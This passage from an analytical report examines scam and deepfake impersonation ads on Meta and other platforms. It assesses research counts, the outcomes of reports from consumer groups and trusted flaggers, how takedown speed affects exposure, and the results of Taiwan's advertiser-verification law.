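In May 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, examined similar ads that promised grocery allowances or cash through Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. According to All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors*, the CCDH analysed more than 90,000 ads from the Ad Library. Meta had shown them 215 million times in a single year, nearly six times the total for all earlier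 years on record. Many contained deepfakes of people such as Trump, Joe Biden and Oprah Winfrey.

About 73% of the impressions went to users over 65. Here the scammers used Meta's age filter, so the skew reflects their choice at least as much as the delivery system's predictions. In October 2026 another research organisation, ISD, reported in *Grandma got her gun* on AI-made scam ads that offered fake permits to carry a concealed weapon. The ads reached millions and often targeted older people and veterans.

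The average advertiser in the CCDH study had 151 ads removed and kept running new ones. One account, Golden Help For All, had 1,335 violations. The Tech Transparency Project had already listed it as part of a scam network, so the two counts overlap, and adding them would double-count the overlap.

The CCDH also found 86 nearly identical ads that used the same video. Meta removed 48 of them and left 38 running. Another ad, with a fake Trump promoting a grocery card, ran for about 21 hours in December before Meta removed it. It reached between 200,000 and 250,000 people, more than a hundred times the Austrian average. An ad that runs for less than a day can therefore reach very few people or a great many, depending on its budget.

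The CCDH estimates that Meta earned $14.3 million from the ads. The sum may include earlier years, but either way it comes to roughly $57 to $67 per thousand impressions, while Meta's internal estimates imply $1.28 for scam ads worldwide. The difference is probably because advertisers pay more to reach older Americans choosing health insurance. The ads account for about 0.004% of the 15 billion scam ad impressions a day that Meta estimated in 2024, but about 0.2% of the $7 billion a year it earned from scam ads. Impression counts can therefore understate how much a campaign matters for revenue, and presumably for victims.

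### How large a share of all ads

None of these counts measures the share of Meta's ads that are scams, because each began with a search for suspicious ads. Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026), in *The Scam Ad Machine*, instead collected every ad they could find that had English text and had recently run in the EU or the UK. They work for Gen, which sells security software and so gains when people see advertising as dangerous. Over 23 days they collected 14.57 million ads and classified 4.51 million of them, or 30.99%, as leading to a scam, a phishing page or malware.

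The headline figure of "nearly one in three" is correct as a share of ads, but the scam ads received only 304 million of 10.76 billion impressions, or about 2.8%. A user scrolling through Facebook would have seen a scam in about one ad in 35.

| Gen's data | Ads | Impressions | Impressions per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads from the ten most active advertisers | 2.53 million | 58 million | 23 |
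| Other scam ads | 1.98 million | 246 million | 124 |
| All other ads | 10.06 million | 10.46 billion | 1,039 |

Ten advertisers ran 56% of the scam ads but received only 19% of the scam impressions. They seem to have split their campaigns into huge numbers of copies that each ran briefly. That would also explain much of the gap in impressions per ad between scam ads and other ads, so the gap does not show that Meta's auction disfavours scams. Testing whether it does would require comparing impressions per euro spent, but the European database gives no spending figures for ordinary ads.

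Gen does not publish its classifier's error rate, and even a low one could distort the impression total. If the classifier wrongly flagged honest ads that received 1% of all honest impressions, those ads would account for about 105 million of the 304 million flagged impressions, more than a third. Gen probably also missed some fraudulent ads. It judged ads by the websites they led to, which would miss many ads like the Austrian investment frauds that opened a Messenger chat.

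Gen's total is about 13 million scam impressions a day. If Europe received a tenth of the 15 billion a day that Meta estimated worldwide, its total would be more than a hundred times Gen's. Gen covered only English-language ads, and Meta's "higher risk" category may be broader than Gen's, but the gap is large enough that 2.8% is hard to treat as an upper limit.

### Meta's removal total

Meta answers such studies with its own count of removed ads. After the CCDH report, Stone again cited the more than 159 million scam ads Meta removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That averages about 10 million worldwide every 23 days. Gen counted 4.51 million scam ads, nearly half as many, in one language and one region. Some of Gen's ads are presumably among those Meta removed, so the share Meta missed can't be calculated from these two numbers.

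Removal totals are also hard to interpret over time, because they rise if Meta gets better at finding scams, but also if scammers post more of them or split each campaign into more copies. When Meta removed 48 of the 86 ads with the same video, it added 48 to its total while the campaign went on. Across the data in Corrons et al., Meta similarly took down one ad while others with identical links and nearly identical text ran until they expired.

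According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, Meta reported in early December 2025 that it had removed 134 million ads, but Stone had already given Reuters that number in early November. If the number covered the year to early November, Meta was removing about 430,000 ads a day. At that pace, the total would have reached about 158 million by the end of December, so the final figure of 159 million does not suggest that Meta sped up removals after Reuters published the internal documents.

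### When Meta cleans the searches

All these counts except Meta's own depend on the Ad Library, which Meta controls, and records disappear from it. Auer and colleagues had collected almost 2,300 ads for a single fake boutique, but when they later searched for its name, they found none. Under the DSA's one-year rule, the ads should still have been there. In other cases the Ad Library indicated that an ad had several versions but displayed only one, so the fraudulent version may not have been shown.

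Meta has also removed ads to keep outsiders from finding them in searches. In 2024 it feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser, according to a Reuters story in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had noticed that Japanese regulators used the Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company was fighting scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

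Within a few months the searches were returning fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not introduce the rule. Meta then added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook" for markets including Europe and the United States.

Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms at the same time, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on Facebook and Instagram. The deletions did protect users from those particular ads. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater" because it distorts what the database is supposed to show.

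Both can be right. Suppose scammers run 10,000 ads, and 1,000 of them contain a celebrity's name that regulators search for. If Meta deletes 950 of those, the regulators find 95% fewer scam ads, but the total has fallen by only 9.5%. A keyword count is reliable only if the company doesn't know the keywords, or treats ads that contain them the same as other scam ads.

This affects counts of impersonation more than counts of other fraud, because celebrity names are among the first terms investigators search for. Europe was among the markets listed for the playbook, and Auer and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2025, so their figures may already reflect some cleaning. A text search cannot find a famous face that appears only in the video, so a deepfake ad whose caption never names the person can escape both the regulator's search and Meta's clean-up.

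Stone's defence does not explain everything the Austrian team saw. By looking up the account that ran it, they found an ad with the text "Benko admits where the money really went", apparently about the bankrupt Austrian property investor René Benko. Meta had not deleted the ad, since it was still in the database, but the Ad Library returned nothing when they searched for a phrase from its text. Auer and colleagues could not tell from outside whether this was a technical fault or a deliberate restriction.

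## What happens after a fake is reported

The Ad Library shows which scam ads Meta has removed, but not how Meta responds when someone reports one. Consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics have tested this by reporting items themselves and recording the outcome. Some also measured takedown latency, the time from an item's publication or first report to its removal.

### The consumer groups' 893 notices

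Between December 2025 and March 2026, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and consumer groups in 13 countries reported financial ads to Meta, TikTok and Google. They searched the platforms' ad databases for words such as "loan", "cash" and "cryptocurrency". They picked out ads that seemed plainly illegal, for example because the lender was missing from the EU's registers, and reported them through the platforms' own forms (BEUC, *Sponsored by Scammers*, 2026).

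| Outcome | Meta | TikTok | Google | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 503 | 360 | 30 | 893 |
| Ad taken down after the notice | 146 (29%) | 79 (22%) | 18 (60%) | 243 (27%) |
| Notice rejected | 216 (43%) | 74 (21%) | 7 (23%) | 297 (33%) |
| Notice ignored | 90 (18%) | 73 (20%) | 5 (17%) | 168 (19%) |
| Ad gone before review | 51 (10%) | 134 (37%) | 0 | 185 (21%) |

TikTok's removal rate looks worse than Meta's mainly because many of the ads were gone before TikTok reviewed them. Excluding those ads, TikTok removed 35% and Meta 32%. Google's 60% is based on 30 notices, so one decision changes it by more than three percentage points.

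The table shows outcomes at one point in time, but the status of the ads kept changing. BEUC adds Meta's rejected and ignored notices together and concludes that more than 300 fraudulent ads remained active. This is probably too high, because most scam ads run for only hours or days. The groups reported four ads from an advertiser called "Fast Loan". Meta removed one, ignored one report and replied that the advertiser had withdrawn the other two. A few weeks later the Ad Library listed three of the four as removed by Meta, although the advertiser's account was still active. The "gone before review" row, by contrast, may include ads that were still online. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026) includes an ad that TikTok described as withdrawn when it still seemed to be online.

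Meta may have rejected some reports for reasons that had little to do with the ads. Its form asks for a link, but BEUC found that Meta rejected every report that contained one and responded properly only when given the ad's ID number. Meta rejected the Slovenian group's report, saying the group had sent a link to the whole Ad Library, which the group denies. After the group wrote back, Meta took the ad down. BEUC also used the same legal argument to report two ads that promised "fast loans without verification". Meta rejected the first report and replied to the second that it was unclear which law the ad broke. The groups appealed nine of Meta's decisions. Meta removed two of the ads, upheld six decisions and ignored one appeal.

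BEUC's examples with dates range from an ad that TikTok removed "straight away" to one that Google took down a month after the report, once BEUC had sent it a link to the relevant EU law. In another case, Google took 22 days to reply, and then only asked for a link to the ad. BEUC gives no average response time.

BEUC also does not state how many of the 893 ads impersonated anyone. The examples in the annex are mostly offers of loans and trading profits, and none of the captions names an impersonated person. The 27% therefore measures how platforms handle complaints about dubious financial ads in general. Reports of deepfakes might succeed more often, since a defence minister selling shares is more obviously fraudulent than an expensive loan, or less often if the reviewer believes the video.

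*Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, includes the companies' replies. Google said it blocks more than 99% of violating ads before they run, and Meta again cited its removal total for 2025. TikTok said it acts against violations and that scammers constantly adapt. Google's and Meta's figures cover what their own systems catch, so they do not explain why two thirds of the notices about ads that were still running led to no removal.

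### What accredited reporters achieve

The DSA requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has accredited to report illegal content. Three trusted flaggers published results for 2025 that cover scams in detail.

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that tracks disinformation and fraud, reported Facebook pages behind scam ads, according to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026). Greece Fact Check's *Trusted Flagger Report for the Year 2025* (2026) deals almost entirely with financial and medical scams. The Austrian institute ÖIAT also reported hate speech, bullying and violations of people's image rights, according to its *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

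| Organisation | Reports in 2025 | Removed | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunk.org | 1,468 to Meta | 99.8% of reports | Mean of 75.4 hours |
| Greece Fact Check | 778 to Meta | 89.6% of reports | Sometimes up to a month |
| ÖIAT | 164 to five platforms, covering 456 items | 45% of items | On Facebook mostly within 48 hours, but one to four weeks for almost a fifth |

The Greek figure comes closest to measuring what happens to reported AI impersonation. Deepfakes of politicians, bankers, investors and celebrities dominated the financial scams that Greece Fact Check reported, and fake endorsements by well-known Greek doctors were common among the medical ones. The figure doesn't separate deepfakes from other scams, but an overall removal rate of almost 90% suggests that Meta usually acts when an accredited organisation reports a deepfake.

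ÖIAT's lower rate is partly due to the kinds of content it reported. Platforms removed links to phishing pages quickly and reliably, but they often kept posts that violated a person's right to their own image. ÖIAT explains that a phishing link is visibly illegal, while an image-rights complaint requires the platform to weigh one person's interests against another's. Similarly, the French flagger Point de Contact saw 97% of all the content it reported removed, but only 64% of the non-consensual intimate images, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. A doctor whose face appears in a fake ad would therefore probably do better to report it as fraud than as a misuse of their image.

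Meta's decision times varied widely around Debunk.org's average. In the fastest week Meta took 7.4 hours on average to decide 76 reports, and in the slowest it took 332.8 hours, almost 14 days, to decide ten. ÖIAT also writes that in several separate investigations Facebook often took more than three weeks to react to scam ads ÖIAT had reported. When a report contained several links, Facebook mostly left the ads up. According to Auer in *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* (McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), Meta often removes a handful of ads within days but stops responding to larger batches.

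Flaggers told McNamara and colleagues that Meta accepts at most 20 links per report. Debunk.org got around this limit by reporting pages instead of single ads. Its 1,468 reports covered 26,255 pages, about 18 per report, and led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads. That is roughly 4,000 ads per report, compared with at most 20 if the ads had been reported individually. The ads had a combined EU reach of 2.34 billion before they were removed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many further views the removals prevented.

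Reports from ordinary users seem to fare much worse than those from trusted flaggers. Greece Fact Check reports that Meta had left the same or similar content online after users complained, whereas in BEUC's test Meta took down almost all the ads that trusted flaggers reported. The exceptions included an ad promising €30,000 a month in passive income. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes a test in which Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' notices about hate speech. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online.

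These comparisons don't separate the effect of the reporter's status from that of the report's quality, because accredited organisations have trained staff and choose strong cases. A cleaner test would send the same ads through both channels in random order.

A successful report also does little if the advertiser can keep posting ads. Greece Fact Check saw pages post new scam ads after Meta had removed earlier ones, and one page created 11,000 ads in a week. Reuters reported that in a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 56% of the offending ads came from unauthorised advertisers the regulator had already flagged to Meta. A Meta spokesman replied that the company acts on the vast majority of reports within days.

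### Fifty fake nudes on X

The best controlled test of reported AI images concerns nudity, not fraud. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist and posted them on X. Posing as the person in each image, they reported 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice.

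X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the others in three weeks and took no action against the five accounts that had posted them.

X may have judged whole accounts, so the images in each group cannot be treated as independent. Even so, if X had picked five of the ten accounts at random, the chance of picking exactly the five copyright accounts would have been 1 in 252. The legal basis of the report almost certainly made the difference, though the experiment covers one platform and one kind of image.

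Many victims of impersonation cannot use the copyright route because the copyright in a photograph or video usually belongs to whoever took it. The clone of David Taylor-Robinson came from footage of a conference talk, and the organiser may own the rights to it. A broadcaster has a stronger claim if scammers copy its news footage.

### What EU transparency data measure

The DSA also requires platforms to explain each moderation decision in a "statement of reasons" and send it to a public database. The database mixes two delays, which complicates its use for measuring takedown times. *Automated Transparency* (2024) separates them into moderation delay, the time from when an item is posted to the platform's decision about it, and upload delay, the time from that decision to its entry in the database.

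The newest figures cover upload delay, the time between a platform's decision and its submission of that decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that in the second half of 2025, Snapchat submitted its decisions on the same day and YouTube generally did so a day later. A platform that took a month to remove a deepfake and then recorded the decision immediately would have an upload delay of zero.

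*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) reports that, when the database was new, TikTok applied 89% of its moderation decisions on the day the content was created. This figure covers every kind of content, much of which software can recognise easily, and leaves out everything that TikTok failed to act on. If a platform removed 10 of 100 fakes on the first day and never found the other 90, the database would record same-day action in 100% of cases.

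### Why speed matters

How much a removal achieves depends on how many views would still have come. Suppose that a post gets the most views at the start and that its hourly views then halve every *h* hours. The share of all its views that it has received after *t* hours is:

Share already seen = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

If *h* is six hours, which is an invented figure, a post removed after one hour has already received about 11% of the views it would get if it stayed up. After 24 hours, when the remaining views have halved four times, it has received 94%, and after 48 hours, 99.6%. The table also includes a post whose audience fades more slowly and two ads whose budgets Meta spends at an even rate.

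| Removal after | Post, views halve every 6 hours | Post, views halve every 2 days | Ad with a 12-hour budget | Ad with a 7-day budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 1% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 29% | 100% | 14% |
| 48 hours | 99.6% | 50% | 100% | 29% |
| 75.4 hours (Debunk.org's average) | 99.98% | 66% | 100% | 45% |

For the fast-fading post, cutting the delay from 48 hours to 24 would prevent only another 6% of the views, while cutting it from 24 hours to one would prevent a further 83%. For the slower post, the cut from 48 hours to 24 would prevent about 21%. Real posts are less regular. Li and colleagues note that online content typically peaks within 30 hours, so some posts gain views before they fade, and a recommendation system can revive an old one.

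Published research is consistent with this. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) simulates the spread of illegal content among users, with takedown delays based on measured ones, and finds that exposure rises steeply and nonlinearly with delay. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of posts that disappeared from Facebook around the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, estimates that removing posts from news sources prevented only 21.2% of their engagement. In the formula, a post has 21.2% of its views still to come after about 2.2 halvings, or about 13 hours if *h* is six.

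Most rules and tests measure response time from the report, so they don't count the views a fake gets before then. In October 2025 Greece Fact Check's founder, Thanos Sitistas, found a Facebook deepfake of a British investor that already had 12.3 million views. He told McNamara and colleagues that he reported it and Meta removed it right away. Measured by response time, this would be a near-perfect result. In the six-hour example, a fake first reported after 12 hours has already had 75% of its views. Removing it immediately would prevent the remaining 25%, and removing it 48 hours after the report would prevent about 0.1%.

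An ad's views depend on the advertiser's budget and don't fade over time. Removing an ad halfway through a seven-day campaign could therefore prevent half its views, but only if Meta also stops the scammer from spending the rest of the budget. If the scammer has $1,000 and Meta removes the ad after $500, the remaining $500 can buy the same number of views for a copy, either through the same account if it stays open or through another one.

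Short ad campaigns can end before Meta acts on a report. Debunk.org describes a network of more than 1,100 Facebook and Instagram pages that posed as Interpol, Europol and the European Central Bank and offered refunds to people who had already lost money to fraud. Individual ads often ran for only 6 to 15 hours. Debunk.org reports an average response time of 75.4 hours, so between 5 and 12 such ads could run one after another before Meta decided on a report about the first. Meta eventually removed 874 of the pages, along with 29,156 ads. Removing the pages mattered more, since most of the ads had presumably finished.

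### Deadlines in law

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule and can seek $53,088 per violation (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). The act does not cover scams that fake an endorsement from Martin Lewis or a bank.

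Li's audit suggests that such a law can change what platforms do, because X acted only on the reports with legal force. Li told Hindi that rapid removal could also take down legitimate material, and that victims must still find and report every image themselves. The reach of such a law is also limited. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one website that apparently ignores all takedown requests, and another where posts disappear within days, probably before a request can take effect.

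A 48-hour removal limit works better for intimate images than it would for scam ads. A nude deepfake can harm the person in it for as long as people can find it, so removing it after two days can still prevent years of harm. By then, a scam ad may already have collected its victims' contact details.

The EU's DSA covers all illegal content, including scam ads, but sets no deadline in hours for acting on reports. Platforms must handle notices in a timely, diligent and objective manner, and those from trusted flaggers without undue delay. Debunk.org proposes using the response times it measured to help decide what is reasonable. The average was 75.4 hours, which would breach a 48-hour limit and is more than three times the 24 hours that Taiwan allows for scam ads.

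Paul O'Brien, head of financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, doubts that duties triggered by reports can do much. He told McNamara and colleagues that the DSA deals with fraudulent ads "after the fact". A platform risks liability for a loss only if someone had reported the specific ad that caused it, and victims can rarely identify that ad months later. A deadline that started at publication would partly answer this objection, but it would require platforms to look for fakes themselves, and the DSA imposes no general obligation to monitor what users post.

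### Removing the copies

O'Brien also sees more than 50 slightly different versions of a single ad from the same advertiser. If each version had the same reach and Meta removed only the reported one, 98% of the campaign would continue. Reporting all 50 would take three reports at 20 links each, and the scammer can generate new versions faster than a small organisation can list them.

Courts and legislators have begun to require platforms to remove copies of a reported item as well as the item itself. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that Meta, once notified of a deepfake ad using the likeness of a well-known German doctor, must also remove near-identical ads without waiting for a new notice. The Take It Down Act requires platforms only to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

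The reach of a copy duty depends on whether it covers near-identical versions or only identical ones. Platforms often find copies by perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short code and compares the codes. Li and colleagues point out that edited versions can easily get past this filter. If a scammer crops the video, changes its colours or adds a border, the file is no longer an identical copy, but it still shows the same doctor recommending the same pills. A duty that covers near-identical versions would catch these edits if the platform's matching is good enough. A new deepfake of the same doctor with a different script would be harder to classify.

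Meta removed only 48 of the 86 Medicare ads with the same video, so it could improve on its recent record without the most advanced matching. But looser matching could also remove fact-checkers' warnings, which often show a clip of the fake they expose, if the system compares only pictures and sound.

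## Identity checks in Taiwan and face matching in Singapore

By the time a platform removes a reported ad, some people have already seen it. Taiwan and Singapore try to stop scammers earlier through advertiser verification, which checks an advertiser's identity before its ads can run. Singapore has also pressed Meta to compare the faces in ads with those of public figures. Taiwan has published more results than Singapore, but its official figures show a far larger effect than Meta's internal tests do.

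### Taiwan's rules from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, scammers in Taiwan advertised investments in the names of Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chipmaker TSMC, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. That September, the interior ministry approved a measure requiring platforms to remove a suspected fraudulent investment ad within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine of NT$120,000 (less than $4,000) per violation, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

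Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but regulators were still dissatisfied months later, according to Reuters stories on the Pulitzer Prizes website. Scammers can also get around a rule that covers only financial ads by advertising a free course and bringing up the investment later in a private chat.

In 2024 the government extended the duty to all advertisers. Taiwan's official gazette, 總統府公報, published the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 31 July. Its main duties for large ad platforms carry these fines:

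| Duty | Ordinary fine | Fine in serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verify whoever places or pays for an ad | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$1 million to NT$25 million |
| Show in the ad who placed and paid for it, and whether it contains a deepfake or an AI-made likeness | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$1 million to NT$25 million |
| Remove a scam ad by the deadline in an official notice | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million |

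A platform that knows of a scam ad and fails to act is also liable, along with the advertiser, for the losses of people who believed it. In serious cases the government may order internet providers to slow or block the platform. The deadline for removal is 24 hours, and the duties to verify and disclose took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

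The law covers only some platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準* bases coverage on the risk of scam ads and whether more than 5% of the population, or about 1.15 million people, visit the platform each month. The ministry's first list of covered platforms included Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. A scammer who can't pass the identity check could still advertise on a smaller site.

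The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* lists several ways advertisers can prove their identity. Someone who applies online sends an identity document and confirms it by one further method, such as a digital certificate, a one-time password, a matching bank account or a live video call. During a call, the platform has to check that the person is really there, for example by asking random questions, and guard against recorded videos, masks and simulated images. A one-time password shows that the applicant controls a phone, which does little against a forged document. A bank account is stronger because it leads investigators to someone a bank has already identified. None of these methods stops a scammer from paying a real person to apply.

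### The fines Meta feared and the fines it paid

Meta's staff wrote that Taiwanese regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. That is slightly more than the law's ordinary maximum of NT$5 million (about $167,000 in mid-2025). The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

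The documents help explain why. Staff estimated that 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke at least one rule against false advertising or banned products. This implies total ad revenue there of about $1.9 billion. At $180,000 each, about 10,600 unverified scam ads would have cost Meta all of that revenue. The ministry's scans found more than seven times that many suspicious investment ads in one week of 2024, although the scans also covered other platforms.

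The actual fines were much smaller. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$500,000, or about $16,600, for each of two Facebook ads that did not disclose who was behind them (Taipei Times, 2025). Weeks later it fined Meta NT$15 million for 23 more cases, or about $21,800 each (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan's fines on Meta for 2025 totaled about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. The threat of a fine for every ad therefore probably did more to change Meta's conduct than the fines themselves.

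Disputes over ad removal continued. From May 2025, the Taipei city government sent Meta official notices every day or two about scam ads it had found. In June and July, the city reported Meta for missing the 24-hour deadline and asked for the company to be fined, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

### Two official counts that move in opposite directions

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has scanned advertising platforms for high-risk ads since December 2023. In an October 2025 report to the legislature, it compared the worst single week with a recent weekly average. Investment ads had fallen 99%, from 77,484 to about 837, and ads that impersonated someone had fallen 96%, from 38,139 to about 1,685. Two months later the ministry gave Reuters slightly smaller declines, 96% for investment ads and 94% for impersonation ads.

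The counts have since fallen further. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports a weekly average of about 388 investment fraud ads and 670 impersonation ads in June 2026. Impersonation ads have declined less than investment fraud ads and now outnumber them. The ministry does not say how many of these ads used AI, and a scammer can impersonate Jensen Huang with an ordinary photograph.

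Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates any decline, because the worst week is unusual. The fall to 837 investment ads would be about 96% if an ordinary week in 2024 had 20,000, and 83% if it had 5,000. But the choice of baseline cannot explain the whole gap between the ministry's figures and Meta's tests, in which verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in markets such as Taiwan and Singapore. The fall to 837 would be 29% only if an ordinary week had about 1,180 ads, one sixty-sixth of the peak.

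Other Taiwanese data are more mixed. Taiwan's financial regulator also collects scam ads and reports them to Meta and Google. 陳 (2025), a reporter for a Taiwanese financial news site, gives its totals. The public can report suspected scams on Fraudbuster, a government site where officials or the impersonated people confirm which reports are correct. *United Against Fraud* and the ministry's report to the legislature together give the number of confirmed reports for two periods. Figures for victims come from TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025).

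| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment ads in the ministry's scans | 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 | About 388 a week in June 2026 | −99% |
| Impersonation ads in the ministry's scans | 38,139 in the worst week of 2024 | About 670 a week in June 2026 | −98% |
| Scam ads in Meta's tests | Not published | Immediately after verification | Up to −29% |
| Scam ads the financial regulator reported | About 21,800 in January to May 2024 | 23,330 in January to May 2025 | +7% |
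| Confirmed Fraudbuster reports | About 15,000 a month to September 2025 | About 38,000 a month to mid-July 2026 | About +150% |
| Investment fraud cases | 186 a day in December 2024 | 90 a day by March 2025 | −52% |

The regulator's count rose in the first five months after the new duties took effect, when the ministry's count should already have been falling steeply, possibly because the regulator's staff searched harder. Confirmed Fraudbuster reports rose more, but the site also takes reports of messages and other content besides ads, and downloads of its app roughly doubled to nearly 70,000 over the period. Eight users have filed more than 10,000 reports each. These numbers are consistent with a real fall in scam ads, but also with scammers moving from ads to other routes.

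The victims' figures allow a rough correction for general trends. Investment cases fell from 186 to 90 a day, a drop of 52%. TVBS News gives 48%, but that is the share that remained. Other kinds of fraud, which depend less on investment ads, fell by 20% over the same months, from 314 to 250 a day. If investment cases had also fallen by 20%, there would have been about 148 a day. The actual 90 is 39% lower, which is closer to Meta's 29% than to the ministry's 96%. However, the comparison starts from a single month, and banks were tightening their own controls at the same time.

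### Comparing Meta's tests with the ministry's figures

Meta's tests measured only the immediate effect of verification. The ministry's figures cover more than a year in which Taiwan also introduced an AI system that scans ads, the Fraudbuster site, removal deadlines and joint work with companies. The 2024 law also lets banks restrict suspicious accounts. In December 2025 the legislature gave the authorities added powers to have suspected accounts flagged, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025). If verification removed 29 of every 100 scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove 67 of the remaining 71 to reach the ministry's 96% reduction.

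Meta's documents suggest why verification alone would not achieve that. According to one internal analysis, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this refers to total volume, verified advertisers produced a third of the problematic ads. Excluding every unverified advertiser would then have cut such ads by at most two-thirds, and some of those advertisers could return by passing the check. Large political advertisers in the United States had passed an identity check and still ran scam ads.

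The definitions may differ as well. Meta's staff probably counted ads that broke company rules, and those rules did not cover most of the examples that Singapore's police sent. The ministry's scans could miss ads that scammers have reworded to avoid its search terms. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, an average of about 88,000 a week. The ministry's scans found about 1,060 a week in its two categories in June 2026. Either Meta now removes nearly all scam ads before the scans reach them, or the scans find only a small part of the total.

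A proper comparison would measure impressions, since one widely shown deepfake can do more harm than a thousand ads that hardly anyone sees. Starting well before January 2025, independent reviewers would judge a weekly random sample of ad impressions in Taiwan by one fixed definition of a scam. They would also need a comparison country, which is hard to choose because Meta may show the ads blocked in Taiwan there instead. If this raised scam exposure from 100 to 110 in the other country while exposure fell from 100 to 71 in Taiwan, the comparison would put Taiwan's fall at 35% instead of 29%. Meta could avoid the problem by requiring verification worldwide from a random half of new advertisers and comparing the two halves.

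### Ads that move to other countries

Displacement is the movement of scam ads to other countries, accounts or platforms after one route closes. Meta's staff observed it. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries with the same ad, and Meta's delivery system divides the budget among them. When verification blocks the ad in Taiwan, the system shows it more often in the remaining countries. According to a document from March 2025, "revenue was redistributed/rerouted" and the harm moved too.

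For example, a scammer may have a budget that buys 1,000 impressions, spread evenly over four countries. If one of them is Taiwan and Meta blocks the ad there, the other three get about 333 impressions each instead of 250. Taiwan's exposure falls by 100%, but worldwide exposure stays the same.

Meta does not publish what share of blocked ads it shows elsewhere, and Reuters reports only that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue. The table assumes one million scam impressions a day in Taiwan and the 29% cut found in Meta's tests.

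| Share of the blocked impressions shown elsewhere | Fall in Taiwan | Worldwide fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| Half | 290,000 | 145,000 |
| Nine tenths | 290,000 | 29,000 |

The global gain would also depend on ad prices, because the same budget could buy more impressions in a country where they cost less than in Taiwan.

Some impersonation ads are probably harder to shift to other countries than others. A deepfake of Elon Musk can attract victims in most countries, but one of Sophie Chang speaking Mandarin would be much less effective outside Taiwan. To target another country, the scammer would have to make a new fake with another celebrity. Generative AI has made that easier, but Meta's delivery system cannot do it just by moving the budget.

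A national rule may do little to hinder an advertiser. When Meta's system kept the reporter Jeff Horwitz from targeting Taiwan and Singapore, he ran his test ads in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that verification in one country would move harm to other countries unless Meta enforced it globally. They warned that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too.

Scammers can also stay in Taiwan and change their method. The ministry's priorities for 2026 include warnings in private messages and friend requests, which have no advertiser to verify. Between November 2024 and July 2026, the messaging app LINE acted against 142,006 accounts involved in fraud.

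### What checking every advertiser would cost

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate must cover either very many accounts or much more than the checks. Meta said it rejected that company because its process took too long.

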